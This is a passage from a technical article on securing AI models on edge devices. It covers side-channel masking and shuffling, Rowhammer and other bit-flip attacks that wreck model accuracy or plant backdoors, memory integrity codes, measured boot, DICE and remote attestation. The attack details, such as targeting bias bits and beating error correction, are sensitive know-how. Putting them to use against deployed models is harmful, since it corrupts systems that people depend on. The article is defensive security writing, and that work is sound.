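Defending against these attacks takes extra circuit area and computing time. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) measured an area-delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times. This figure is the increase in circuit area multiplied by the increase in computing time, so a design with twice the area that took two and a half times as long would score 5. Their design withstood tests with millions of power recordings.

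Those tests covered attacks that examine one part at a time. An attacker can also combine the signals from both parts, which normally takes many more recordings because the noise combines too. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes an early masked design that more than doubled inference time. On the paper's low-noise test board, a combined attack needed well under 40,000 recordings. A camera processing video on less than 5 watts would struggle to run masking throughout its accelerator, and may need to reserve it for the decryption circuit.

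### Shuffling, and how its order leaked

Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs the multiplications in a new random order each time, so the attacker no longer knows which weight produced which part of the recording. If a weight can appear in any of *n* positions, its correlation with the recording at a fixed moment falls by a factor of about *n*, and the attacker needs about *n*² times as many recordings, or about 81 times as many for a nine-weight filter. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine positions can reduce this to about nine times as many.

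Shuffling the multiplications fails as a protection if their order leaks. Software usually creates the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To turn a large random number into a position in the list, it divides and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) traced a leak to this division, which small processors may perform in a software loop that depends on the numbers being divided. An attacker can recover the order from the same kind of recordings, sort the multiplications and continue as if they had not been shuffled.

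BlackJack's defence is a hardware shuffler, which adds 0.56% to computing time, while shuffling in software more than doubles it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) instead redesigns the software shuffling with a masked remainder calculation, and this version resisted a correlation attack on a small Arm processor.

### Changing the weights without changing the model

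Another idea is to keep replacing the weights with different ones that compute the same function. Consider two layers with a ReLU between them:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *z* = *Vh* + *c*

Let *P* be a matrix that reorders the neurons and *D* a diagonal matrix that multiplies each by a positive number. The device replaces its weights with:

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹

ReLU treats each neuron separately, and multiplying a number by a positive factor does not change its sign. The new middle values are therefore *h*′ = *DPh*, and the next layer undoes the change:

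*V*′*h*′ + *c* = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹*DPh* + *c* = *Vh* + *c*

If a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 6, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 60. Multiplying the incoming weight by 3 and dividing the outgoing weight by 3 changes them to 6 and 2, so the same input becomes 30 and then 60.

If the weights change often enough, an attacker can't combine thousands of recordings of the same multiplication. The chip maker NXP described the method in a 2024 patent application, including a version that changes the weights for every inference. Oesch and colleagues consider it weaker than masking, because reordering the values only moves them and multiplying them by positive factors preserves their signs. They leave open whether it adds anything to masking and shuffling.

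Changing the weights only at start-up would do little against an attacker who leaves the device running for ten days. That attacker does not need the original weights, since any complete set computes the same function. Changing them for every inference avoids this problem but takes extra time and memory.

The identity holds only in exact arithmetic. An 8-bit integer can store values from −128 to 127, so multiplying a weight of 100 by 1.5 gives 150, which doesn't fit, and multiplying a weight of 3 by 1.5 gives 4.5, which has to be rounded. A device could avoid these errors by only reordering the weights, but their values would then stay the same.

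Scaling also fails with some other activation functions. ReLU6, for example, caps its output at 6. It leaves an input of 5 unchanged, but if the device first multiplies that input by 3, ReLU6 cuts the resulting 15 to 6, and dividing by 3 gives 2 instead of 5. The curved functions GELU and sigmoid do not allow free scaling either. Reordering still works with all three, but wherever a network adds the outputs of different layers, the device has to reorder those outputs in the same way.

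A device that compares its weights with one approved hash would also reject the transformed weights. It would instead need to check the original model and the code that transforms it.

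## Altering model weights and detecting the change

An attacker may want to change a model's weights instead of copying them, so that a camera stops recognising people or a car misreads a road sign. There are four points between the flash chip and the accelerator's arithmetic where this is possible:

| Attack | Access needed | What changes | Does secure boot detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the file | Root access (A2), or the flash chip in hand (A3) | The stored model | Only if its checks extend to the model file |
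| Writing to memory | Control of the kernel or of a flawed accelerator driver (A2) | The loaded copy | No |
| Rowhammer | An ordinary program on the device (A2) | A few bits of the loaded copy | No |
| Disturbing the accelerator | Usually the device in hand (A3) | The results, but not the weights | No |

Replacing the file is usually the easiest of these attacks and gives the attacker the most control. The new file can contain a complete model with a backdoor, and it survives a restart. The other three attacks happen after secure boot has finished and leave the file intact, so a restart removes their effects.

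An attacker can disturb the accelerator with the same kind of fault used in the attacks on boot checks described earlier. A voltage drop during a multiplication can produce a wrong sum, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next image is processed with the correct ones. To disrupt a camera's model for one minute at 30 frames a second, an attacker might have to disturb 1,800 inferences without crashing the chip.

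### What one flipped bit does

In an 8-bit integer weight, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 gives:

00000101 = 4 + 1 = 5

10000101 = −128 + 4 + 1 = −123

Flipping the lowest bit would only turn 5 into 4.

A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five exponent bits (*e*) and ten fraction bits (*f*). Its value is normally:

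±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f* / 1024)

For 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *f* is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight only to about 0.5005.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all weights in a typical network. If the number is at least 1 but less than 2, flipping that bit gives an exponent that the format reserves for infinity and "not a number", which does not happen with 0.5. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result for 1.5 in the 32-bit format as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but the correct result is "not a number".

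### Random flips and chosen flips

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by at most 128 steps, so 8-bit models tolerate random flips well. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 64 random bits in each of ten models. The median accuracy hardly changed on most of them.

Earlier attacks therefore searched for the most damaging bits. *DeepHammer* (2020) needed at most 24 bit flips for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and only two for MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier. But this search requires the exact weights and some test data, and the attacker must then flip every chosen bit.

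Abumandour and colleagues found that biases, the constants added to a model's sums of weight-input products, are an easier target than weights. An 8-bit model computes these sums in 32 bits and usually stores its biases in 32 bits as well. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes one product by 128 times the input, which is at most 128 × 128 = 2¹⁴. Flipping bit *k* of a bias, counting from zero, changes the sum by 2ᵏ. Flipping any of a bias's top 17 bits (bits 15 to 31) therefore changes the sum by more than the worst possible flip in a weight.

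In ResNet18, an image classifier, one random bit flip among the 32-bit values reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a random flip among the 8-bit weights. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture to find the biases, but doesn't need to know the value of any weight.

### Rowhammer

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh it regularly. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The repeated accesses make cells in those rows lose charge faster, so some bits flip before the next refresh.

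To attack a model, the attacker's program first tests its own memory for cells that flip. It then releases that memory so that the operating system gives it to the program loading the model. Finally, it repeatedly accesses the neighbouring rows to flip those cells. The attacker never writes to the model's memory, so the usual access permissions do not block the attack.

Many memory chips use Target Row Refresh as a defence against Rowhammer. It tracks the most frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers access decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones they are hammering.

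Flipping a chosen bit is difficult because few memory cells are vulnerable. *ROBBIN* (2026), which uses Rowhammer to insert a backdoor, cites a figure of 0.05% of cells. Rowhammer may also flip nearby bits, and a single unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin the model and reveal the attack.

Suppose that only one cell in 100 million can flip, and the attacker has tested 1 GiB of memory, or 262,144 pages. The chance that any page has a vulnerable cell in one exact position is about:

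262,144 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.26%

An earlier attack needed to flip an average of 28 specific bits in one small network. Abumandour and colleagues calculate the chance of flipping all 28 at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. If an attack can use any bit of the biases instead, the chance of at least one useful flip is about 95% or higher for each of the six image and speech models in the study. In simulations at this level of vulnerability, their attack reduced models to random guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded.

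### Attacks on real memory

Abumandour and colleagues also ran their attack on a server with ordinary DDR4 memory, where about 37 bits per million could flip. After the initial search for vulnerable cells, each attack took 24 to 32 seconds. The table compares their results with those of Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025), who attacked the memory of a workstation graphics processor, NVIDIA's RTX A6000.

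| Source | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet50, 16-bit, top exponent bit | 1 | 80.26% | 0.02% to 0.08% |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet50, 16-bit, fraction bit | 1 | 80.26% | 80.24% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet18, 8-bit | 13.9 on average | 95.9% | 10.1% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | DS-CNN, speech commands, 8-bit | 2.4 on average | 92.0% | 9.0% |
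| Abumandour and colleagues | MobileNetV1, person detection, 8-bit | 5.3 on average | 85.4% | 50.2% |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 128.5 on average | 62.2% | 25.0% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the person-detection task and 25% on the questions given to Llama. The GPUHammer figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. But on average across five models, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the accuracy.

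GPUHammer found only eight bit flips in the four parts of memory it tested, with error correction switched off. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch error correction on, including on its Jetson products, according to Rankiteo (2025).

That advice held for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated memory accesses on the rows that cause bit flips instead of splitting them equally between those rows and decoys. The attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs. It also defeated error correction on the A6000 and gave an ordinary program root access to the host computer. An attacker with root access can rewrite any weight directly, without flipping bits in the model.

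GPUThor caused no flips in the newer or differently built GPU memories that the researchers tried.

### How much of this applies to edge devices

None of the accuracy figures above comes from LPDDR, the low-power memory in most phones and many edge computers. DS-CNN and MobileNetV1 are small enough for edge devices, but Abumandour and colleagues attacked them on a server. No one seems to have published a Rowhammer attack on model weights in an edge accelerator's LPDDR.

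Low-power memory is not inherently safer from bit flips, though. *TRRespass* (2020) caused flips on five of 13 phones with LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X, despite Target Row Refresh. The researchers did not attack a model, and they drew no conclusion about how common the problem is, partly because phones of the same model can contain chips from different manufacturers. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which LPDDR4 needed as few as 4,800 accesses to flip a bit, compared with 10,000 for DDR4.

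Bit flips remain a problem in newer memory. *Phoenix* flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices it tested, though DDR5 is used mainly in PCs and servers. Memory built to the coming LPDDR6 standard will count accesses to each row, according to 3DTested, so it can signal that a row needs attention before bits in neighbouring rows flip. A software update will not add this protection to a car or robot already in service.

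As with the driver flaws, the attacker must first run a program on the device. On a camera with one fixed application, an attacker who can do that might be able to replace the model file instead.

### Signing the model

Replacing the model file is the easiest attack to stop, because the device can treat the model like another boot stage. The manufacturer signs a package that contains the compiled model, its settings, its version number and the intended device type. The device copies the package into memory that untrusted programs cannot change, applies the secure boot acceptance rule to that copy, and runs the same copy if it passes.

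The package needs to include the settings because they can matter as much as the weights. If a camera raises an alert when its model is at least 50% confident, changing the threshold to 99.9% would stop most alerts.

Integrity checks also need to cover the compiled code. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, found widespread opportunities for bit-flip attacks in the executable programs that compilers make from neural networks. Defences that cover only the weights miss these attacks.

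A device that keeps training its own model can't rely on the manufacturer's signature alone. When Abumandour and colleagues trained models for 50 more rounds, up to 40% of the 8-bit weights changed, and each change alters the hash. The device can protect its new weights with a MAC, using a key that only it holds.

*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) reviews a way to obtain such a key without storing it. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip's memory cells settle into their own pattern of ones and zeros at power-on. The chip can derive a key from this pattern, which ties the model to that device. But temperature, voltage and ageing alter some of the bits, so the chip has to correct them to get the same key every time.

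### Verified read-only storage

Hashing a large model before every start takes time. The Linux feature dm-verity instead checks each block of a read-only partition as programs read it.

Linux's dm-verity uses a tree of hashes. For a 1.5 GB model in blocks of 4,096 bytes, the bottom of the tree contains about 366,000 hashes of 32 bytes each. These fill 2,862 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 23, and the hashes of those 23 fit in one. The manufacturer signs the hash of that last block, called the root hash. When Linux reads a block of the model, it hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root, which takes at most four hashes. The tree adds less than 1% to the model's size.

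If the signed boot software contains the dm-verity root hash, the secure boot chain also covers the model, and a replaced file causes a read error. The manufacturer then has to issue a new signed root hash with every new model. Dm-verity checks data only when the device reads it from storage, so it cannot detect a change to the copy in DRAM.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory checks DRAM for errors. Lin and colleagues believe that the workstation GPUs they attacked with GPUThor store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. The error-correcting code allows only certain combinations of bits, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

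After one flip, the closest valid combination is the original, so the memory controller restores it. After two flips, two or more valid combinations may be equally close, so the controller reports an error it cannot correct. After three flips, the data may be only one bit away from a different valid combination. In that case, the controller flips a fourth bit and passes on the wrong data without reporting an uncorrectable error.

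GPUThor found 387 double flips and two triple flips across its four GPUs when error correction was off. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until the GPU was reset. The corrupted data remained usable for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped, long enough for an attack on some host computers.

Error correction still makes attacks harder, and it blocks the single-bit flips that GPUHammer relied on. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. According to OSG (2026), which passed the guidance on to research-computing centres, NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU and monitoring the error counts, because error correction alone is not a complete defence.

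Some memory chips also correct errors internally, but researchers say in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that they proved this "does not stop RowHammer" on DDR5.

### Changing encrypted weights without the key

Error-correcting codes use no secret, so an attacker who can write to memory can alter the data and supply a matching code. Counter-mode encryption, which the proposed Tessera design uses, lets an attacker change chosen bits without knowing the secret key.

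With weights *M* and keystream *K*, the encrypted data is again *C* = *M* ⊕ *K*. Suppose the attacker flips some bits of *C*, marked by ones in a mask Δ. The device decrypts the result as:

(*C* ⊕ Δ) ⊕ *K* = *M* ⊕ Δ

The same bits flip in the decrypted weight. Here is a weight of 5 with a made-up keystream:

| Step | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 00000101 | 5 |
| Keystream | 01101110 | Unknown to the attacker |
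| Encrypted weight | 01101011 | |
| Encrypted weight with the top bit flipped | 11101011 | |
| Decrypted result | 10000101 | −123 |

If the attacker also knows the original weights, perhaps because the manufacturer left some layers of a public model unchanged, they can choose Δ to replace those weights with any others without learning the key.

Rowhammer can also alter weights protected by this encryption, because flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted weight. With AES-XTS, which Axis cameras use, the same flip would scramble the whole 16-byte block containing it and may damage the model more.

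### Authentication codes over memory blocks

To detect changes in DRAM, an accelerator can store a MAC for each block and recompute it whenever it reads the block.

The MAC has to cover each block's address and version number as well as its data. Without the address, an attacker can swap two blocks along with their MACs. If the version number is missing, the attacker can save an old block and put it back later, which is called a replay attack. The accelerator has to keep the version number on the chip, or protect it with a hash tree whose root is on the chip.

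These checks use memory bandwidth. An 8-byte message authentication code for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, before counting version numbers and integrity trees.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses XOR to combine the message authentication codes (MACs) of all the blocks in a layer into one short value. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could rearrange a layer's blocks without changing that value. To prevent this, SeDA includes each block's address, version, layer and position in the block's MAC.

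The researchers compared SeDA with two earlier approaches on a simulated edge NPU, modelled on the one in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip. One approach, based on Intel's SGX, keeps MACs, version numbers and a hash tree in DRAM. The other, MGX, computes the version numbers on the chip and keeps only the MACs in DRAM.

| Protection | Block size | Slowdown on the simulated edge NPU |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | 64 bytes | 21.10% |
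| SGX | 512 bytes | 5.84% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.95% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 2.90% |
| SeDA | Chosen for each layer | Almost none |

SeDA added 0.03% to memory traffic. All these figures come from simulations of 13 neural networks, not a physical chip. In a real phone, the main processor would also compete for memory, so the overheads could differ. The comparison still supports Xuan and colleagues' main point that most of the overhead comes from fetching extra data, and that designers can avoid most of it because a neural network's memory accesses are predictable.

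SeDA's savings delay the result of the check. The accelerator can verify a layer only after reading all its blocks, and by then it has already begun computing with them. To save more, SeDA can keep a single value for the whole model, but then the check finishes only when the inference does. A robot that used this method would have to hold back each movement command until the check had passed.

SeDA's encryption is less convincing than its integrity check. To save circuitry, it runs AES once per block, then XORs the result with one of AES's round keys to get the keystream for each 16-byte part. AES calculates these round keys from the main key. If two parts of a block contain only zeros, XORing their encrypted forms gives the XOR of two round keys. With 128-bit AES and neighbouring round keys, an attacker could use that value to calculate the main key and read the weights. The MACs use a separate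 key, so they should still reveal any changes.

### Checking the arithmetic

Memory checks cannot detect a fault inside the accelerator, because the weights arrive intact and the error happens afterwards. Detecting such a fault requires checking the results.

Repeating the whole calculation would double the work, but there is a cheaper test for matrix multiplication, which Slalom, the 2019 system mentioned earlier, uses. Suppose the accelerator should compute *z* = *Wx*. Before the model runs, a trusted program chooses a secret random list of numbers *s* and calculates *t* = *sW* from the verified weights. After each multiplication, it checks whether:

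*s* · *z* = *t* · *x*

For a small example, let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 5), and let *s* be (4, 3). Then *t* is (8, 19). An input of (3, 2) gives *z* = (8, 10), and the two sides agree:

4 × 8 + 3 × 10 = 62, and 8 × 3 + 19 × 2 = 62

If a flipped bit turns the weight of 5 into −123, *z* becomes (8, −246). The left side is then −706, and the check fails.

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the accelerator does a million multiplications, while the check needs only 2,000. The trusted program has to keep *s* secret, because an attacker who knows it could look for errors that cancel out in the check. It must also check everything between the matrix multiplications, including the biases, where Abumandour and colleagues found flips most damaging.

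Simpler checks look for implausible values instead of verifying the arithmetic. One defence limits each layer's outputs to their normal range. It did not reduce the success of Abumandour and colleagues' attack, because 8-bit models already limit their outputs to nearly the same range. Another defence, Aegis, adds extra outputs at several depths of the network and picks one at random for each input, so that damage to one layer affects only some answers. But the attack's targets affected nearly all these outputs, and the median number of bit flips needed to reduce ResNet18 to random guessing rose only from four to six.

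### From a verified file to a particular output

If a camera verifies its model's signature at eight and misses an intruder at nine, the signature shows only that the file was genuine at eight. In between, an attacker could have changed the weights in memory, given the accelerator the address of a different model, or disturbed the calculation. These attacks leave the file unchanged, so checking its signature again would not detect them.

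Checking the loaded copy again at intervals narrows this gap. Reading 1.5 GB from memory that delivers 10 GB a second takes 0.15 seconds, so one check a minute uses 0.25% of the memory's time if the chip can hash that fast. But a bit flipped just after one check could affect up to 1,800 frames before the next. An attacker who controls the kernel could also restore the original weights before each check. Test inputs with known answers can reveal a badly damaged model but may miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular trigger.

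To link an output to a model, the device has to check the weights as the accelerator fetches them, verify the arithmetic, and release the output only if both checks pass. A trusted component could then sign the output together with hashes of the input and the model. If that component had checked only the model file at start-up, its signature would show which model the device loaded, but not which weights produced the output.

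## Proving what a device runs and containing a compromised one

Before a manufacturer's server sends a camera an AI model, or the key to one, it needs evidence of what software the camera is running, and malware on the camera must not be able to fake that evidence. Secure boot does not provide this evidence. wolfSSL's *Measured Boot using wolfBoot* points out that after the signature checks finish, the running software has no record that they passed.

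### Measured boot

Measured boot creates a record of the software a device loads at startup. Each stage computes the hash of the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a protected register, usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Measured boot alone lets unapproved software run and leaves whoever reads the record later to decide what to do about it, but a device can also use secure boot, which blocks such software.

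Software cannot write a chosen value to the register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value *R* with a hash of that value joined to the new measurement *m*:

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ∥ *m*)

Extending the register is the only way to change it apart from a reset, according to the firmware company 3mdeb (2020). With the common SHA-256 hash, the register starts at zero, according to System Knowledge's *TPM and Measured Boot*.

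Suppose the boot ROM measures a bootloader, the bootloader measures the Linux kernel, and the kernel measures the application that runs the model. Their hashes are *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃:

*R*₁ = H(0 ∥ *m*₁)

*R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ∥ *m*₂)

*R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ∥ *m*₃)

Now suppose an attacker replaces the kernel. The genuine bootloader measures the new kernel before running it, so the register contains *R*₂′ = H(*R*₁ ∥ *m*₂′). The malicious kernel can report any hash for the application, including the correct *m*₃, but the register will then contain H(*R*₂′ ∥ *m*₃), which differs from *R*₃. To hide the change, the attacker would need to find a value *x* for which H(*R*₂′ ∥ *x*) = *R*₃, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

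This argument holds only if the boot ROM is trustworthy, since nothing measures it, and if the register can't be reset without restarting the processor. An attacker who could reset the register alone could feed it the approved hashes one after another. This is a risk with a separate TPM chip, because an attacker may be able to reach its reset connection on the circuit board.

The register's value shows whether something changed but not what, so the device also keeps a log of the components and their hashes. A server can apply the formula to the logged hashes, check that the result matches the register's value, and then look in the log for the component that changed.

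UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes a second use for these registers, called sealing. The TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only if the registers hold particular values, or values that a chosen key has signed. The signed version suits devices that receive updates, because every new kernel changes a register's value.

The bootloader's configuration determines what goes into the record. U-Boot is a common bootloader for embedded devices. When it starts Linux in its older mode, it measures the kernel, the initrd and the boot arguments by default, but it measures the device tree only if the developer turns that option on.

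### Secrets that depend on the software

Many small chips have no TPM. For these, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). It derives a secret from the software instead of recording hashes in a register. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the process, which starts from a secret *S*₀ that is unique to the chip:

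1. After a reset, the DICE code, typically in the boot ROM, hashes the first layer of software.
2. It combines the hash with *S*₀ to produce a new secret, *S*₁.
3. It blocks access to *S*₀ and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It starts the first layer and passes *S*₁ to it.

One permitted way to combine them is HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function:

*S*₁ = HMAC(*S*₀, H(layer 1))

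Nobody can work backwards from *S*₁ to *S*₀. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* repeats the step for each later layer, using a key derivation function:

*S*ₙ₊₁ = KDF(*S*ₙ, H(layer *n* + 1 and its settings))

If an attacker alters layer 1, that layer receives a different *S*₁, and every later secret changes too. The altered layer cannot calculate the original *S*₁ because *S*₀ is already locked.

The device also derives a key pair from each layer's secret. The current layer uses its private key to sign a certificate for the next layer's public key, and the manufacturer certifies the first layer's public key at the factory. A server can follow these certificates from the manufacturer to the software now running.

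A legitimate update also changes the secrets, which would make data encrypted with the old ones unreadable. Google's profile therefore allows a second series of secrets for stored data. These depend on whose signing keys the device accepts and on whether it is in normal, debug or recovery mode, but not on the exact code. The data stays readable after an update but not after a switch to debug mode. This works well only with secure boot, which has to keep other software from obtaining the same secrets.

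If a bug in layer 1 leaks *S*₁, an attacker can impersonate a device running that version. Once the manufacturer patches layer 1, the device derives a new *S*₁ that the attacker cannot calculate from the old one, and servers can stop accepting the old version. A leak of *S*₀ is much worse, because the attacker can then calculate the secret for any software, including future patches.

### One request for a model key

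The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a general architecture for remote attestation called RATS. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, include the protection of machine-learning models among its uses, and count the customer who bought the device as a possible attacker. For a camera that already stores an encrypted model, the exchange could go like this:

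1. The camera requests the model key. The key server replies with a challenge, an unpredictable number called a nonce.
2. A protected part of the camera, such as its TEE, collects the hashes of the loaded software. It signs them together with the nonce, using an attestation key that ordinary software cannot read.
3. The key server forwards this evidence to a verifier. The verifier checks that the nonce is the right one and uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature comes from a genuine camera.
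4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
5. The verifier signs its result. The key server applies its own rules, such as whether this camera belongs to a current customer, and releases the key.

One server can do both jobs. Alternatively, the camera can get the signed result from the verifier and present it to several services, as a traveller presents a passport.

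The nonce stops an attacker from replaying old evidence. But a compromised camera could pass the challenge to a healthy camera and submit the healthy one's answer. To guard against this, the signed evidence can include a new public key whose private key stays inside the healthy camera's TEE. If the server encrypts the model key with that public key, the compromised camera can't decrypt it.

Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a nonce shows the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be older. A camera that last started 90 days ago may sign the hashes it recorded at startup together with a nonce it received this morning.

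### What the evidence has to cover

A record that stops at the operating system leaves out most of what determines an AI device's output. Oesch and colleagues recommend keeping an approved description of each device's model, preprocessing, runtime and accelerator configuration. The examples below apply this recommendation to a camera.

| Component | What an unrecorded change could do |
|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | Remove the isolation between jobs, or copy the weights elsewhere |
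| Runtime and driver | Give the accelerator the address of a different model |
| Preprocessing | Crop a doorway out of every picture before it reaches the model |
| Weights and compiled code | Make the model ignore a particular person |
| Settings | Raise the alert threshold until the camera almost never raises an alert |

Many of these components load after the boot stages. AMD's NPU, for example, reloads its firmware whenever the chip wakes from sleep. A trusted part of the device must measure each component when it loads, because a hash from an untrusted application proves little. For a large model, that trusted part can record the root of a dm-verity hash tree instead of hashing the whole file. Google's profile allows this, provided the device keeps checking each block as it loads.

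Oesch and colleagues point out that a server can learn nothing about an attached accelerator from measurements of the main processor alone. A host computer could pass every check while its accelerator card runs old firmware with a known bug.

RATS treats a device that combines several components as a composite device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router in which each plug-in unit produces evidence about itself and the main unit sends all of it to the verifier. An accelerator with its own key could produce such evidence by signing the hash of its firmware. Without a key, it has to rely on the main processor, which can report the firmware file it sent but not what the accelerator is running after an attack.

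NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that calculates the expected value of the first register on Jetson modules. On Orin, its inputs are the MB2 bootloader, the trusted operating system and UEFI. UEFI records its own measurements in other registers. The inputs do not include the graphics processor's firmware or any AI model, so a manufacturer must add its own measurements if it wants a server to check either one.

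### Firmware TPMs, leases and attesting accelerators

A firmware TPM provides the functions of a TPM chip in software inside a TEE, so a device doesn't need a separate chip. NVIDIA introduced one for Jetson in version 6.1 of its JetPack software. It runs as a trusted application in OP-TEE on Orin modules and, according to NVIDIA's current documentation, also on Thor.

NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains how the Orin version gets its identity. The manufacturer burns a random 256-bit secret into each chip's fuses. Early boot software derives a seed from this secret and the serial number, and the trusted application later uses the seed to derive the TPM's identity key. In the factory, the manufacturer obtains a certificate for this key and stores the certificate in the device's encrypted key blob.

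NVIDIA requires a different secret for each device, but its key tool can assign the same value to a whole batch. If a manufacturer used that option in production, an attacker who extracted the secret from one device could combine it with the other devices' serial numbers to calculate their identities.

A firmware TPM has no wires on the circuit board for an attacker to probe or reset. But it depends on secure boot, because the bootloader handles the seed. An attacker who takes over the bootloader, perhaps with a voltage fault, may be able to obtain the seed and imitate the TPM.

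Other suppliers offer firmware TPMs for existing Arm hardware. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ZEDEDA and SecEdge Partner to Strengthen Edge AI Security with Hardware-Rooted Protection* (2026), SecEdge's firmware TPM will be part of ZEDEDA's edge platform and needs no hardware changes.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes a broader design for running a company's model on a customer's hardware, though not a particular deployment. Before releasing weights, data or credentials, a verifier requires attestation of the platform that will run the model and provenance showing where and how the weights and other components were built. Both are needed because an approved platform can load a poisoned model and a sound model can run on a compromised platform. The machine that built the model must also supply evidence about itself.

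In Microsoft's design, a release is a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence. If someone changes the software on site, the device's next evidence won't match the approved state and the lease will expire.

Microsoft warns that customers must also trust accelerator drivers and DMA. If the path to the accelerator is unprotected, a privileged program may be able to read or alter the decrypted weights. Attestation does not fix this, because a device can pass every check and still expose the weights if the approved configuration leaves them in ordinary memory.

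Some data-centre accelerators can attest for themselves. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has specified a common evidence format for devices in cloud servers. NVIDIA describes a data-centre system that treats even the cloud provider as untrusted and releases secrets only after the protected environment has proved its integrity. No maker of edge accelerators seems to have published an equivalent. The gap is widest for products like Qualcomm's AIC100 and the Hailo-8, which run their own firmware on their own controllers, and narrower for the STM32N6, where the main program also schedules the NPU.

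### Evidence that is true but misleading

A device's state can change immediately after it signs its evidence. More frequent checks help only if the device measures itself again each time. If an attacker takes over the kernel through a driver bug, the boot hashes don't change, and the camera can keep using them to renew its lease indefinitely. The server could require a restart before each renewal, which would clear an attack that exists only in memory, but the attacker could then repeat it. Ending a lease also doesn't recover a key that someone has already copied.

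A model with a backdoor also passes verification if the manufacturer approved it. Microsoft suggests limiting what any model can do by placing a fixed program between the model and the equipment it controls. The program allows only listed actions, within set limits. A robot's model could still choose a bad movement within those limits, but the program would block any movement outside them.

An attacker who has the attestation key can forge evidence without the device. A program on an ordinary computer can take the server's nonce, add the approved hashes and sign the result, and every check will succeed. This is a realistic risk, since the researchers who glitched Tesla's HW3 computer obtained the key that identifies it to Tesla's servers. Birkholz and colleagues describe several levels of protection for attestation keys, from ordinary process isolation to hardware that resists voltage faults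 and side channels.

A server can't challenge a device that is offline. Sealing still works offline because the TPM compares the registers without a network, but it can't account for anything the manufacturer has learned since the device last connected. A lease that expires needs a clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. Someone who controls Linux could set that clock back and keep using an expired lease. For disconnected devices, Microsoft advises enforcing the rules locally and postponing risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence.

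Attestation evidence lists the firmware versions on a device, so an attacker who intercepts it learns which known bugs to try. The device should encrypt the evidence and send it only to a verifier it has authenticated.

### One captured device and the rest of the fleet

Attackers will compromise some devices despite these protections, so the manufacturer has to keep the damage from spreading. The most basic measure is to give each device its own credentials with limited authority. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign software for the others. Separate credentials prevent an attacker from using one camera's key to access another, but an attacker who finds a bug in the cameras' shared firmware can still exploit it on all of them.

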